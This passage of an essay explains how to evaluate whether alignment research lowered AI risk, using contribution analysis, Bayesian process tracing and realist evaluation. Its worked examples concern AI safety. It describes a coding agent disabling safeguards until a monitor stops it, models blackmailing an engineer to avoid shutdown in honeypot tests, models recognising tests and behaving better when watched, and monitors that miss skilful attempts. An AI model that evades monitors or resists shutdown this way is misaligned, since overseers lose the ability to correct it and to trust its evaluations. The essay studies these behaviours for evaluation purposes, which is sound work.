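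A harder test may come soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. So limited capability will explain less and less of any future safety, and it will be hard to tell when it no longer explains any. If much more capable models continue to behave well in real use, the case for alignment training will be much stronger, though relying on real use for this evidence is alarming.

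Step 5 depends on whether an evaluator can obtain the evidence. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts of an earlier Anthropic assessment and obtained further evidence, and both organisations revised what they had written. This is close to what Mayne had in mind. The October 2026 review was, by its own description, "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

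METR had far more access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR sensibly published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any evidence table about a private company's models should have a column showing which evidence can't be discussed, so that readers can tell a link with no evidence from one whose evidence is confidential.

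Training probably improved the behaviour of some Anthropic models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessors even when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. After step 6, a fair revision of the claim might therefore be that alignment training made the models behave better in some settings, but that nobody has shown it to be a main reason why the catastrophic risk was low in July 2026. By Mayne's criteria, the theory is plausible and Anthropic did train the models, but the evidence for the theory's key elements is patchy and the main alternative explanation is better supported. The revised claim is much weaker than the one in step 1, and an evaluator should be willing to publish it.

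### How far evaluations of research have reached

Evaluators have used contribution analysis on research programmes in other fields, where the results also depend on what other people do with a paper. Their experience gives some idea of how far along the chain an alignment evaluator can expect to get.

Delahais and Toulemonde (2017) wrote up the evaluation of forestry research in the Congo Basin described earlier. They recommended asking experts to review the contribution story, which helps when the evaluators don't know the field well enough to notice a missing rival explanation. They found that the research contributed to management standards and timber certification. These are outcomes, because people outside the research centres changed their rules. Effects on the forests come later in the causal chain, and depend on timber companies obeying the standards and inspectors catching those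 that don't. Even then, a road or a rise in the price of timber could affect the forests more than the standards do.

Downes and colleagues (2019) evaluated research programmes at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government agency that studies how to prevent workplace injuries and illness. They merged the first steps of contribution analysis and narrowed the scope to save resources. Nielsen and Lemire report that Downes and colleagues found the method useful for evaluating *intermediate* effects of research. Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions*, that the study by Downes and colleagues aimed for the middle of three levels that Mayne had defined.

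Dybdal and colleagues explain these levels by how far the evidence reaches:

- In a *minimalist* analysis, the evaluator confirms that the programme delivered its outputs and relies on the strength of the theory for everything after that.
- An analysis of *direct influence* also has evidence of immediate results, and evidence that the programme was instrumental in producing them despite other influences.
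- An analysis of *indirect influence* measures at least some of the later outcomes and checks the assumptions that connect them to the programme.

For workplace safety, the evaluators concentrated on the middle level, even though governments count deaths and injuries at work and the final outcome could have been measured. Injuries also fall when factories close or machines improve, and the effect of a single piece of research would be hard to separate from those causes. Tougri and colleagues likewise measured clinic visits rather than the deaths of mothers or children.

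An alignment evaluator could probably show direct influence for the links that end in a developer's practice. Contribution analysis suits events such as a release delayed by findings from a new test, because the delay has a date and the people who decided on it can explain their reasons.

Contribution analysis does not suit the last link, because it works backwards from a result that has occurred, and an averted catastrophe leaves no such result. For the step from safer practice to lower risk, an evaluator can therefore offer only a minimalist analysis. She can show that the earlier steps happened and argue that the theory is sound, but the fourth and fifth rounds of looking for evidence will not show that a catastrophe was averted. The Anthropic case has the same weakness, even though everyone agreed on the verdict. Contribution analysis can help explain why experts believe that the risk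 was low, but it cannot show that they were right.

Near misses are the closest substitute. Suppose a coding agent starts to disable a developer's safeguards, a monitor raises an alarm and an engineer halts the agent. An evaluator can treat this as a result and take it through all six steps. She can ask which team's research the monitor came from, whether a limit on file access would have stopped the agent a minute later, and how much damage it could have done. But developers only know about the near misses they detect. A monitor that caught every clumsy attempt but no skilful ones could still produce a long list of caught attempts, so such a list could mean that monitoring works or that the worst attempts go undetected.

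### How well evaluators use the method

Contribution analysis is more widely known than used. Nielsen and Lemire searched ten evaluation journals for articles published between 2001 and 2023 and found 202 that mentioned it in the title, abstract or keywords. They kept the 33 that explicitly applied or discussed the method and added 20 publications by Mayne, its inventor, who therefore wrote over a third of the literature they reviewed.

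The numbers mostly show that serious discussion of the method is scarce in these journals, not that the 169 articles Nielsen and Lemire dropped were poor evaluations. They also acknowledge leaving out subject-specific journals, such as those on public health, and reports not published in journals. Many commissioned evaluations end up in such reports, so the method is probably used more widely than 33 articles over two decades would imply.

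Buetti and colleagues searched more widely for health evaluations. They found 926 separate records in fifteen databases, but only seven studies met their criteria. Four were empirical, and the other three were reflections on using the method. At least six of the seven developed their theory of change retrospectively. This is often unavoidable, because the evaluation is commissioned when the programme is nearly over. But an evaluator who already knows the outcome can easily write a theory that predicts that outcome, and then find that the evidence confirms it. Alignment researchers could avoid this problem with little effort by writing down a dated theory before the work begins.

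Nielsen and Lemire cite the evaluator James McDavid's suggestion that, because the method is popular, some evaluations are contribution analyses only in name. In response, they propose quality standards under which evaluators explain why they chose to test some links and not others, identify the most important rival explanations, test these systematically, and revise the theory as a result. If the theory of change is the same at the end of a report as at the beginning, and no rival explanation ever seemed plausible, the evaluator probably wrote a narrative about the programme without testing it.

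Even large institutions with specialist staff have trouble applying contribution analysis. When the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group examined its own evaluations, it found that its evaluators had underused the method or used it inconsistently. In 2025 it brought experienced practitioners together to agree on good practice, which led to its *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (2026). The guidance describes high-quality work at each of the six steps but deliberately does not prescribe how to carry them out. It recommends that evaluators move back and forth between evidence, theory and alternative explanations, so that the theory of change gradually becomes an explanation of what happened. It also recommends that they include the people involved in the programme when they define the theory and refine the claims.

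This is reasonable advice, though it's too early to say whether it has improved evaluations. Applying it to AI requires caution for two reasons. First, a theory that changes with the evidence is hard to refute, which is another reason to keep the old versions. Second, the people most involved in a developer's safety work are mostly its employees, who know the most about how the training went and have the most to lose from an unflattering answer. An evaluator needs their knowledge but should not let them choose the rival explanations.

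None of these reviews shows how often contribution analysis gets the right answer. Researchers could test this by giving evaluators the records of programmes that had also been through randomised trials, withholding the trial results, and seeing whether the evaluators could pick out the programmes that worked. The test would be worth doing because an evaluator who had checked only attendance in the Bangladesh nutrition project might have written a convincing contribution story.

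The method also takes a lot of work to apply properly. After five years of using it, Delahais and Toulemonde warned that they could not promise to analyze more than a few causal questions rigorously. In Burkina Faso, Tougri and colleagues had 39 months of clinic records and interviewed 49 people, but still concentrated on two assumptions. Other evaluators have coped by simplifying the criteria in the Relevant Explanation Finder or narrowing their questions.

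An evaluator of the Sonnet 4.5 work could not give all five links that kind of attention either. If she had money for only one, she should probably choose the link from findings to a training or release decision. There is little evidence for it at present, but much of what is missing should exist in meeting notes, draft release plans and the memories of the people who were present. She should ask for it soon, since people leave companies and quickly forget the details of a delay that was proposed and rejected. She should also speak to someone who wanted to release the model sooner, because that person is likely to know which arguments changed the decision.

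## Weighing the evidence for a link

The evaluator may receive only some of the meeting notes and draft release plans she asks for. She might have an email, testimony from a research lead who is certain the findings mattered, and a memo that does not mention the findings. She then has to decide how much each should change her mind.

Process tracing is a method for weighing the evidence for a link. Political scientists use it to explain single events, such as a government passing a particular tax reform, and evaluators have borrowed it. For each piece of evidence, the investigator asks how likely she would be to find it if the link had held, and how likely if it had not. The evidence is informative only to the extent that the two answers differ.

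In an invented case, a developer planned to release a model in March but released it in April. In February, its auditors had weakened the model's awareness of being tested and found misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. An evaluator is assessing the claim that the developer delayed the release because of these findings, which would be an instance of L3, the link from findings to a training or release decision. Before opening any records, she gives the claim a probability of 50%.

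### Bayes' rule and the four tests

Bayes' rule combines the evaluator's starting confidence with her answers to the two questions. Let *H* be the claim that the link held and *E* the evidence:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / [P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) + P(not *H*) × P(*E* | not *H*)]

P(*H*) is the *prior*, her confidence before she sees the evidence, and P(*H* | *E*) is the *posterior*, her confidence afterwards. With a prior of 50%, the posterior depends only on the likelihood ratio, P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*). If she looks for the evidence and doesn't find it, she replaces each probability in the ratio with one minus that probability.

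She first checks whether the people who decided on the release received the findings before they decided. If the findings caused the delay, she is very likely to find an email showing this, though somebody might have passed the news on in a corridor, so she sets the probability at 0.95. If the findings had nothing to do with the delay, she might well find the email anyway, because developers circulate audit results as a matter of routine. She sets that probability at 0.60. If she finds the email, her confidence rises to

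0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 61%.

If she searches properly and finds no sign that they received the findings, it falls to

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.025 / 0.225 ≈ 11%.

This is a *hoop test*. A claim must pass it to stay in contention, but many false claims pass it too. The evaluation consultancy Itad (2018) used the same two probabilities for a claim that one investor's money had made African forestry look less risky to other investors. The hoop test was whether those other investors had previously put little money into forestry.

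Next she runs a *smoking gun* test by looking for a dated record in which a decision-maker gives the finding as a reason for the delay. People often don't write their reasons down, so she sets the probability of finding such a record at only 0.20 even if the claim is true. Hardly anyone would write one if the claim were false, so she sets that probability at 0.01. Finding the record raises her probability for the claim from 50% to 95%, while failing to find it lowers it only to 45%.

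The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two other tests. A *straw in the wind* is nearly as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so it changes confidence in the claim only a little either way. A *doubly decisive* test combines a hoop test and a smoking gun test. The table shows how each of the four tests changes a prior of 50%, using illustrative probabilities.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the link held | Probability if it did not | Confidence if she finds it | Confidence if she does not |
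|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |

Befani and Mayne suggest first running the hoop tests on both the programme and the rival explanations, then looking for smoking guns only for the explanations that survive. This saves work, because there is little point in reading six months of minutes if the decision-makers never saw the findings.

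The names can mislead, though. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop them because evidence varies in strength by degree. They cite a published example of a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of 4, which would raise someone's confidence from 50% to only 80%. They suggest a ratio of about 1,000 for decisive evidence. The record in the example has a ratio of 20, so it falls well short.

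The evaluator will probably find the email but no record of the reason. Such a record would also show that the decision-makers had the findings, so the chance of finding the email alone is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 if it is false. Finding only the email therefore raises her probability to just 56%, which hardly justifies the effort of asking.

She may do better to look for traces that only this cause would leave. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, considers whether one organisation's report influenced another's strategy. General agreement between the two documents is weak evidence, because many organisations hold the same views. Long passages of identical text are much stronger evidence. Befani puts the probability of finding them at 0.50 if the report influenced the strategy and 0.05 if it did not, so finding them raises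 the probability of influence from 50% to 91%. The equivalent here might be a new release requirement that copies the auditors' scenarios or wording.

### What else could have caused the delay

The value of the smoking gun depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.01, and the evaluator can't set that figure until she has said what else might have happened. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the scene of the crime. The glove is damning if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less informative if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

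In the release case, suppose the developer was short of computing power and told everybody so. A memo crediting the audit would then be very surprising, and 0.01 seems fair. But the developer might have been short of computing power and preferred to tell its staff that it was being careful. Managers would then be about as likely to write the memo as if the findings had really caused the delay. If this cover story accounts for a fifth of the ways the claim could be false, the probability of finding the memo when the claim is false becomes

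0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048,

and the memo takes her to 81% instead of 95%.

The shortage and the findings could both have contributed. Befani and Mayne illustrate this with an invented programme that trains teachers to support girls at school. The girls' results improve, but a local garment factory that employed many of them has also closed, giving them time to study. Evidence that the closure helped does not count against the training, and part of the training may have worked only because the girls had that extra time. To apply Bayes' rule to such a case, the evaluator needs mutually exclusive explanations, such as "mainly the findings", "both about equally" and "mainly the shortage". The boundaries are a bit arbitrary, but without them she could mistake evidence of a shortage for proof that the audit had no influence.

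### Witnesses and copies

The research lead's certainty is also evidence, but it is weak. Befani and Mayne explain why in terms of the same two probabilities. Someone with a stake in a project will probably praise it whether it succeeded or failed. If the evaluator puts the chance that the lead would credit the findings at 0.90 when they caused the delay and 0.70 when they didn't, the quotation raises her confidence from 50% to 56%. A denial would be more informative, because people seldom talk down their own work. If the lead says that the findings made no difference, the evaluator's confidence should fall from 50% to 25%.

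This doesn't assume that the lead is lying. *Quality of Evidence Rubrics for Single Cases* (Aston and Apgar, 2023) notes that staff tend to describe the events they were connected to, whether or not those events mattered. The lead saw the audit, the presentation and then the delay, and may never have heard about the shortage of computing power.

Fairfield and Charman recommend recording testimony as "this person said X" instead of "X". The evaluator then has to ask what else could have led this person to say it. The answer depends on the speaker, so an executive who argued for a March release and now grudgingly concedes that the findings stopped it is a much better witness than the lead. If the evaluator puts the probability of that concession at 0.40 if the findings did stop the release and 0.02 if they didn't, her probability that they did rises to 95%.

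She also has to check where her sources got their information. Suppose a company blog post and an internal review both credit the audit, and each would be twice as likely to do so if the claim were true as if it were false. Either document alone would move her from 50% to 67%. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies the ratios to get 4 and arrives at 80%. But if the blog post was copied from the review, it adds nothing and she should stay at 67%. Treating five such documents as independent would take her to 97%, even though they all repeat one person's opinion.

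Befani adds that the evidence may be less independent when the claim is false. Employees who know that a project failed have more reason to agree on a story before the interviews than employees who can just describe what happened. If five accounts match, the employees may have reported what they each observed, or they may have agreed on what to say.

The correct procedure is to ask how likely the second document is *given* the first, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Fairfield and Charman recommend this, but Befani has found it mostly impractical in real evaluations and prefers to treat a group of related documents as a single piece of evidence. Befani's shortcut is probably good enough for an evaluator with a few weeks, provided the evaluator errs towards grouping too many documents together.

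### An admission in Geneva

The best-known application to an aid programme concerns Ghana's Universal Health Care Campaign, a group of civil society organisations that wanted free health care for everyone. The campaign published a report attacking the national health insurance scheme, which it said covered as little as 18% of the population. The insurance authority called the report inaccurate and methodologically flawed, according to Ghana Business News' *Oxfam dismisses NHIA's reaction to report*.

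Gavin Stedman-Bryce evaluated the campaign on Oxfam's behalf in January 2013, using process tracing (Stedman-Bryce 2013, *Effectiveness Review*). One claim was that pressure from the campaign had led the authority to change how it counted the scheme's active members. The strongest evidence came from an international meeting in Geneva. The news site MyJoyOnline reported that the head of Ghana's delegation, a senior health ministry official, called the report "very helpful" and said it had "prompted us to revise our figures". The government had previously believed coverage was 67%, and the new figure was 34%.

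The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) treats this admission as a smoking gun that justifies high confidence in the claim. A government that has publicly dismissed a report is unlikely to credit it later unless it had an effect. The evidence was weaker for another claim, that the campaign had helped its members work together. There had been little coordinated advocacy before the report came out, so the claim passed a hoop test. Advocacy increased afterwards, but that was only a straw in the wind because other campaigns could have caused the increase.

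Befani and Stedman-Bryce later used the Ghana case to introduce *contribution tracing*. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes it as combining qualitative and quantitative methods, inspired by process tracing and Bayesian updating. The evaluator states a precise contribution claim, decides what evidence would support or undermine it, collects that evidence and updates her confidence with Bayes' rule. Itad adds a last step in which she asks colleagues and other people who know the case to challenge her probabilities.

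To go from 50% to 95% confidence in the claim, someone would need to think the admission 19 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. That is defensible, but a diplomat might say something similar about a revision that was already under way. The official was speaking at a meeting about monitoring health coverage and went on to say that civil society was helping the government improve. Itad also warns that civil servants sometimes exaggerate an outside report's influence because they hope for donors' money. The earlier hostility makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

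The claim is also narrow. The campaign's goal was free health care, but the evidence shows only that it probably helped correct a statistic. Befani advises evaluators to test a specific claim they can demonstrate instead of a broader one they can't. An alignment evaluator could likewise hope to show that one audit delayed one release, but she would need other arguments to show that the delay led to a safer model.

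### Invented numbers and chosen evidence

The Ghana case also shows a weakness in how people use the method. In a report for Sweden's expert group on aid, EBA (2021), Befani recalls reworking Stedman-Bryce's evaluation to imagine what a Bayesian version could look like. Whoever set the probabilities therefore probably already knew about the admission in Geneva, and it is very easy to decide that evidence would have been surprising after you have seen it.

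The remedy is to write down the tests and both probabilities before looking at the evidence. Evaluators can't always do this, because some of the best evidence is something nobody thought to look for. But the evaluator of the release delay can write down in advance that she expects to find an email, and what she will conclude if she doesn't.

Writing tests down first also guards against searching until something turns up. Suppose the audit had no effect, and she reads 30 documents, each with a 1% chance of containing a remark that a hopeful reader could take as crediting it. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such remark is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Even if she were certain to find one when the claim was true, finding it would raise her confidence in the claim from 50% to only 79%. She should therefore say in advance which records she will check, and report the ones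 that contained nothing.

A more basic complaint, and a correct one, is that the probabilities are made up. Fairfield and Charman, who advocate the approach, admit to "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". Nobody has records of 100 delayed releases from which to work out how often managers write down their reasons. One sensible response is to use ranges. If the evaluator thinks the smoking gun has a probability of 0.10 to 0.30 when the claim is true and 0.01 to 0.05 when it is false, finding it raises her probability for the claim to between 67% and 97%. That range is wide, but it reflects what she knows more accurately than "95%" does.

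She can also publish the likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own priors. With a ratio of 20, a reader who began at 20% should end at 83%, and one who began at 80% should end at 99%. They still disagree, but less than before, and each can see whether the remaining disagreement comes from the evidence or from their priors.

It helps to have a sceptic set the probabilities, because Befani argues that people who favour a claim tend to set *both* too low. If the evidence seems very unlikely when the claim is false, finding it strongly supports the claim, and if it seems fairly unlikely when the claim is true, failing to find it barely weakens the claim. The smoking gun in the release example, at 0.20 and 0.01, fits this pattern. A sceptic might propose 0.50 and 0.05, because a well-run company usually records why it delays a launch and managers like to sound responsible. Finding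 the record would then put the probability of the claim at 91%, and not finding it would put it at 34%. The sceptic may be biased too, so the evaluator should publish both sets of numbers.

Some evaluators think the arithmetic isn't worth the trouble. The Centre for Development Impact's *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* compares three ways of using process tracing in aid and recommends a "middle path" of evidence tests and *rubrics*, which are graded descriptions of quality, without formal updating. Aston and Apgar's rubric rates how specifically the evidence points to the programme. At level 1, the evidence shows that something else caused the outcome. At level 3, the claim is equally likely to be valid or invalid, and at level 5, the alternative explanations are implausible.

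Rubrics are easier to explain to a committee and avoid false precision, but they make it harder to combine evidence. Befani calculates that six independent straws in the wind, each with a 0.60 probability of being observed if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false, raise confidence in the claim from 50% to 92%. Ten raise it above 98%. Most people would guess much lower. A reasonable compromise is to use rubrics for most of the evidence and do the calculation for the two or three items on which the conclusion depends.

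A high posterior probability for a link does not mean that the effect is large, and IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* points out that the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect.

### When the developer withholds the records

The developer holds the best evidence on L3 and may decline to share it. If it does, the evaluator should not assume that the records don't exist. If the developer refuses all such requests regardless of what the records contain, the refusal is not evidence about the claim, and her confidence should not change. If it tends to release flattering records, a refusal is weak evidence against the claim. For example, if the chance of refusal is 70% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, her confidence should fall from 50% to 44%.

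Selective disclosure does more harm than refusing to disclose anything. A developer with 40 release memos can hand over the one that credits an audit, and the evaluator can't know what she would have concluded from the other 39. She should request records by date and type before anyone tells her what they contain, including records of releases that went ahead on schedule after a bad finding.

If the developer will not release the records, an outside reviewer who has access could answer questions the evaluator wrote beforehand, such as whether the decision-makers had the findings before they decided and whether anyone cited the findings as a reason. The reviewer could publish a yes or no to each question without revealing anything about the model. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but they would know which tests the claim had passed.

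Outsiders have only the public record on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it contains no mention of a release or training run that the steering results changed. Companies like to publicise safety work that made a difference, though they may have reasons to keep quiet. If an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that there was such a change, and thinks Anthropic would have mentioned a real one 40% of the time and never reported one that didn't happen, the omission lowers that probability to about 38%.

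She could try to make up for the missing records with many small pieces of public evidence, such as blog posts, interviews and the timing of announcements. Six good pieces would together be strong evidence if they were independent. But if all six come from the same company's press office, she should count them as one, which brings her confidence in the link to 60%.

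## Asking where and why a method works: realist evaluation

Suppose the evaluator gets all the records she asked for and becomes confident that the audit delayed the release. She still can't tell whether another audit would delay another release. The manager in charge may have been unusually cautious, or perhaps no competitor was close to launching. Realist evaluation is a way of finding out which circumstances mattered and why.

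Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley developed realist evaluation in the 1990s for criminal justice programmes. They argued that a programme works only if it leads people to make different choices, and that those choices depend on people's circumstances. So they replaced the question "does it work?" with "what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why?" *Realist Evaluation* (Manzano, 2026) describes the aim as refining a theory of the programme rather than passing a universal verdict on it.

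### Contexts, mechanisms and outcomes

A programme supplies resources, such as food, money or information, that change how people reason and behave. Pawson and Tilley call this combination of resources and reasoning the *mechanism*. In this generative account of causation, the evaluator looks for the process that produced a result. The *context* consists of the existing conditions that determine whether the mechanism operates.

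A *context-mechanism-outcome configuration* joins a context, a mechanism and an outcome in one statement. BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation* gives a template for these statements, in which a particular mechanism operated for certain people in one context and produced certain outcomes, while a different mechanism produced different outcomes in another context.

School meals are a simple example. Greenhalgh, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Protocol—the RAMESES II study*, suggest that the same meals could work in two quite different ways. The outcomes in this table are invented:

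| | Rural school in a famine | Inner-city school |
|---|---|---|
| **Context** | Young children arrive hungry | Many teenagers are disaffected |
| **Mechanism** | Food relieves their hunger, so they can concentrate | The meal makes them feel valued and looked after |
| **Outcome** | They learn more in morning lessons | They come to school more often |

An evaluator would reach these two configurations in stages. Suppose she starts with the theory that meals relieve hunger and so help pupils learn. She collects attendance records and test scores, and interviews pupils and staff. In the village, the children who had eaten least at home gain the most, as she expected. In the city, pupils who had a good breakfast gain as much as those who had none, and the benefit disappears at a school that replaced the shared meal with vouchers. Hunger can't explain that, so she adds the second configuration.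 She then tests the refined theory at another city school, where staff hand out packed lunches at the door, predicting that it will see little improvement.

A trial that averaged over all these schools might show a modest benefit. The average would be accurate, but a ministry would not learn from it that vouchers could work in the village and fail in the city.

Realist evaluators also interview differently from most researchers, who are taught to hide their own views so as not to influence the answers. According to TASO's *Realist Evaluation*, a realist interviewer explains her theory of the programme and asks the interviewee to confirm, reject or correct it. This gets to the point quickly, but a polite interviewee may simply agree, so the interviewer should also offer a rival theory and ask which is closer to the truth.

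### Training that carried over to new situations

Alignment training can also improve behaviour in one setting and leave it unchanged in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when the improvement carries over. Anthropic had reported a year earlier that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such dilemmas, known as honeypots, which tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each version did so. The model's initial training predated the publication of the scenarios, so its initial training data could not have described them.

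The sizes below are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| What the extra training examples contained | Size | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these reasoned responses | about 85 million | about 1% |
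| An AI advises a *user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, after training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very like those in the test, the model still misbehaved two-thirds as often as before. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results when they told the model that wrote the examples to think about matters like honesty and human oversight. They removed this instruction before training, but the responses written with it contained more ethical reasoning.

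The advice examples matched the best score with one twenty-eighth of the text, although they looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user describes a dilemma and the AI only discusses it, as when a security engineer at a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. In the honeypots, the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that looked for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the honeypots improved the honeypot score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would therefore have rated the two methods about equal. Kutasov and colleagues call training on honeypot-like dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

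Anthropic had already used the weaker method on two released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial honeypots, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so this comparison is less informative than the experiment on Sonnet 4.

### Three rival configurations

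The advice may have worked because it taught the model *why* some actions are better than others. Kutasov and colleagues favour this explanation, and one of their experiments supports it. To make the advice examples, they had Claude draft each response and then rewrite it to agree better with Anthropic's constitution for the model. When they skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour in the honeypots rose from about 1% to 19%. That is hardly better than no extra training, so the advice format achieved little by itself.

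But the rewriting may have changed several things at once. It could have added reasons, made the AI's character more consistent, or put more emphasis on ethics in general. Good reasoning also can't fully explain the result, because the larger set of honeypot examples contained it too, and the model trained on them did worse in the audit than the one trained on advice. The variety of the situations probably also mattered.

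At least three configurations fit the main results:

- *Principles.* In a model that has had little safety training on tasks where it can act, explanations of good conduct teach general considerations, which it then applies to its own decisions.
- *Character.* In a model that has read a great deal of science fiction about dangerous AIs, the examples make it more likely to respond as the well-behaved character called Claude.
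- *Test recognition.* In a scenario that looks like an ethics test, the training makes the ethical question more conspicuous, and the model gives the expected answer.

Some evidence supports the character explanation. In a version of the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Test recognition is also a possible explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity into text during an audit and found cases where the model believed, but did not say, that it was being tested.

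An experiment could separate the three by varying both the AI's name and how much the task looks like a test. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an untrained model misbehaves 20% of the time under all four conditions. After the advice training, the configurations predict roughly these rates:

| | Named Claude, obvious test | Other name, obvious test | Named Claude, seems real | Other name, seems real |
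|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principles** | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Character** | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| **Test recognition** | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |

All three predict the same result in the first column, so repeating the test only there would not show a researcher which was right. It is more useful to measure how much the effect of training differs between obvious tests and tasks that seem real, a difference statisticians call an *interaction*. If the model has learned principles, training cuts misbehaviour by 18 percentage points in both settings, so the interaction is zero. If it has learned to recognise tests, training cuts misbehaviour by 18 points in obvious tests and has no effect in tasks that seem real, so the interaction is 18 points. The encyclopedia entry *Realist Evaluation* notes that in 2024 Gill Westhorp and Simon Feeny recommended interaction terms for testing configurations,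 so realists need not rely on interviews alone.

The answer may well be a mixture, such as a drop to 2% in obvious tests and to 9% elsewhere. Even a mixed answer would help a developer judge how much to discount the honeypot score.

### What changes in the model, and what changes at the company

In alignment research, "mechanism" can mean how training changes something inside a model, such as which considerations affect its choices. It can also mean how published research changes what developers do, by giving them a method, a warning or an argument. Pawson and Tilley designed their approach to study how people respond to resources like these, so it suits the study of developers much better than the study of models.

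Alignment researchers have less need of realist evaluation, which is built around interviews, because they can train copies of a model on different data and run each copy a thousand times. They can't do this with a human manager. A model's answers in an interview are also poor evidence. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and found that the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. This gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

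For the developers, a realist evaluator would write configurations about how people in different companies might react to the same paper. Here are two invented ones for *Teaching Claude Why*:

| Context | Mechanism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team can delay a release, and managers expect blame if the model misbehaves | The paper makes managers doubt their own test scores | They pay for tests on unfamiliar tasks and wait for the results |
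| Managers have promised a launch date, and customers judge the model by a published score | The paper shows managers that training on similar cases lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour | They train on cases like the test and release a model that looks safer than it is |

The paper would have helped at one company and done harm at the other, but an evaluator who asked only whether developers "used the research" would have counted both as successes.

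Anthropic's conduct looks more like the first row. It trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and Kutasov and colleagues report that every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards received the newer kinds of training. This is good evidence that Anthropic changed a training decision (link L3 in the Sonnet 4.5 example), and it is stronger than any public evidence about the steering work. But the researchers work at Anthropic, as with steering, so an evaluator would learn more from an outside developer, especially one that read the paper and decided against the method.

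Health researchers have used realist evaluation on much the same problem, getting hospitals and clinics to use research findings, which they call knowledge translation. Salter and Kothari (2014), in *Using realist evaluation to open the black box of knowledge translation*, found 14 such studies, six of which were only plans. Four of the eight completed studies got as far as refining their configurations. The evaluators found the method slow and expensive, and had trouble deciding what counted as a mechanism or a context.

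### How realist evaluations go wrong

Pawson later reviewed flawed examples with Ana Manzano-Santaella. Greenhalgh and colleagues summarise the three errors they found:

- Evaluators report that two things go together without explaining why. "Models trained on advice misbehave less" is an association of this kind.
- They rely on interviews alone, although a realist explanation usually needs numbers as well.
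- They produce long lists of contexts, mechanisms and outcomes but never say which context activates which mechanism to produce which outcome.

Bruno Marchal and colleagues made similar criticisms of 18 realist evaluations of health systems. Researchers used "mechanism" and "context" in different senses, often because they had misunderstood the terms, and this lowered the quality of their work.

Even specialists can find the boundary between the terms unclear. De Weger, Van Vooren and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Realist Configuration?*, wrote up an interview about a Dutch health cooperative in two formats. Professionals had designed the cooperative without consulting the policyholders they enrolled in it. The researchers classed this lack of consultation as part of the context in one version and as a strategy in the other. The choice matters because readers tend to treat a context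 as something they must accept and a strategy as something they could change.

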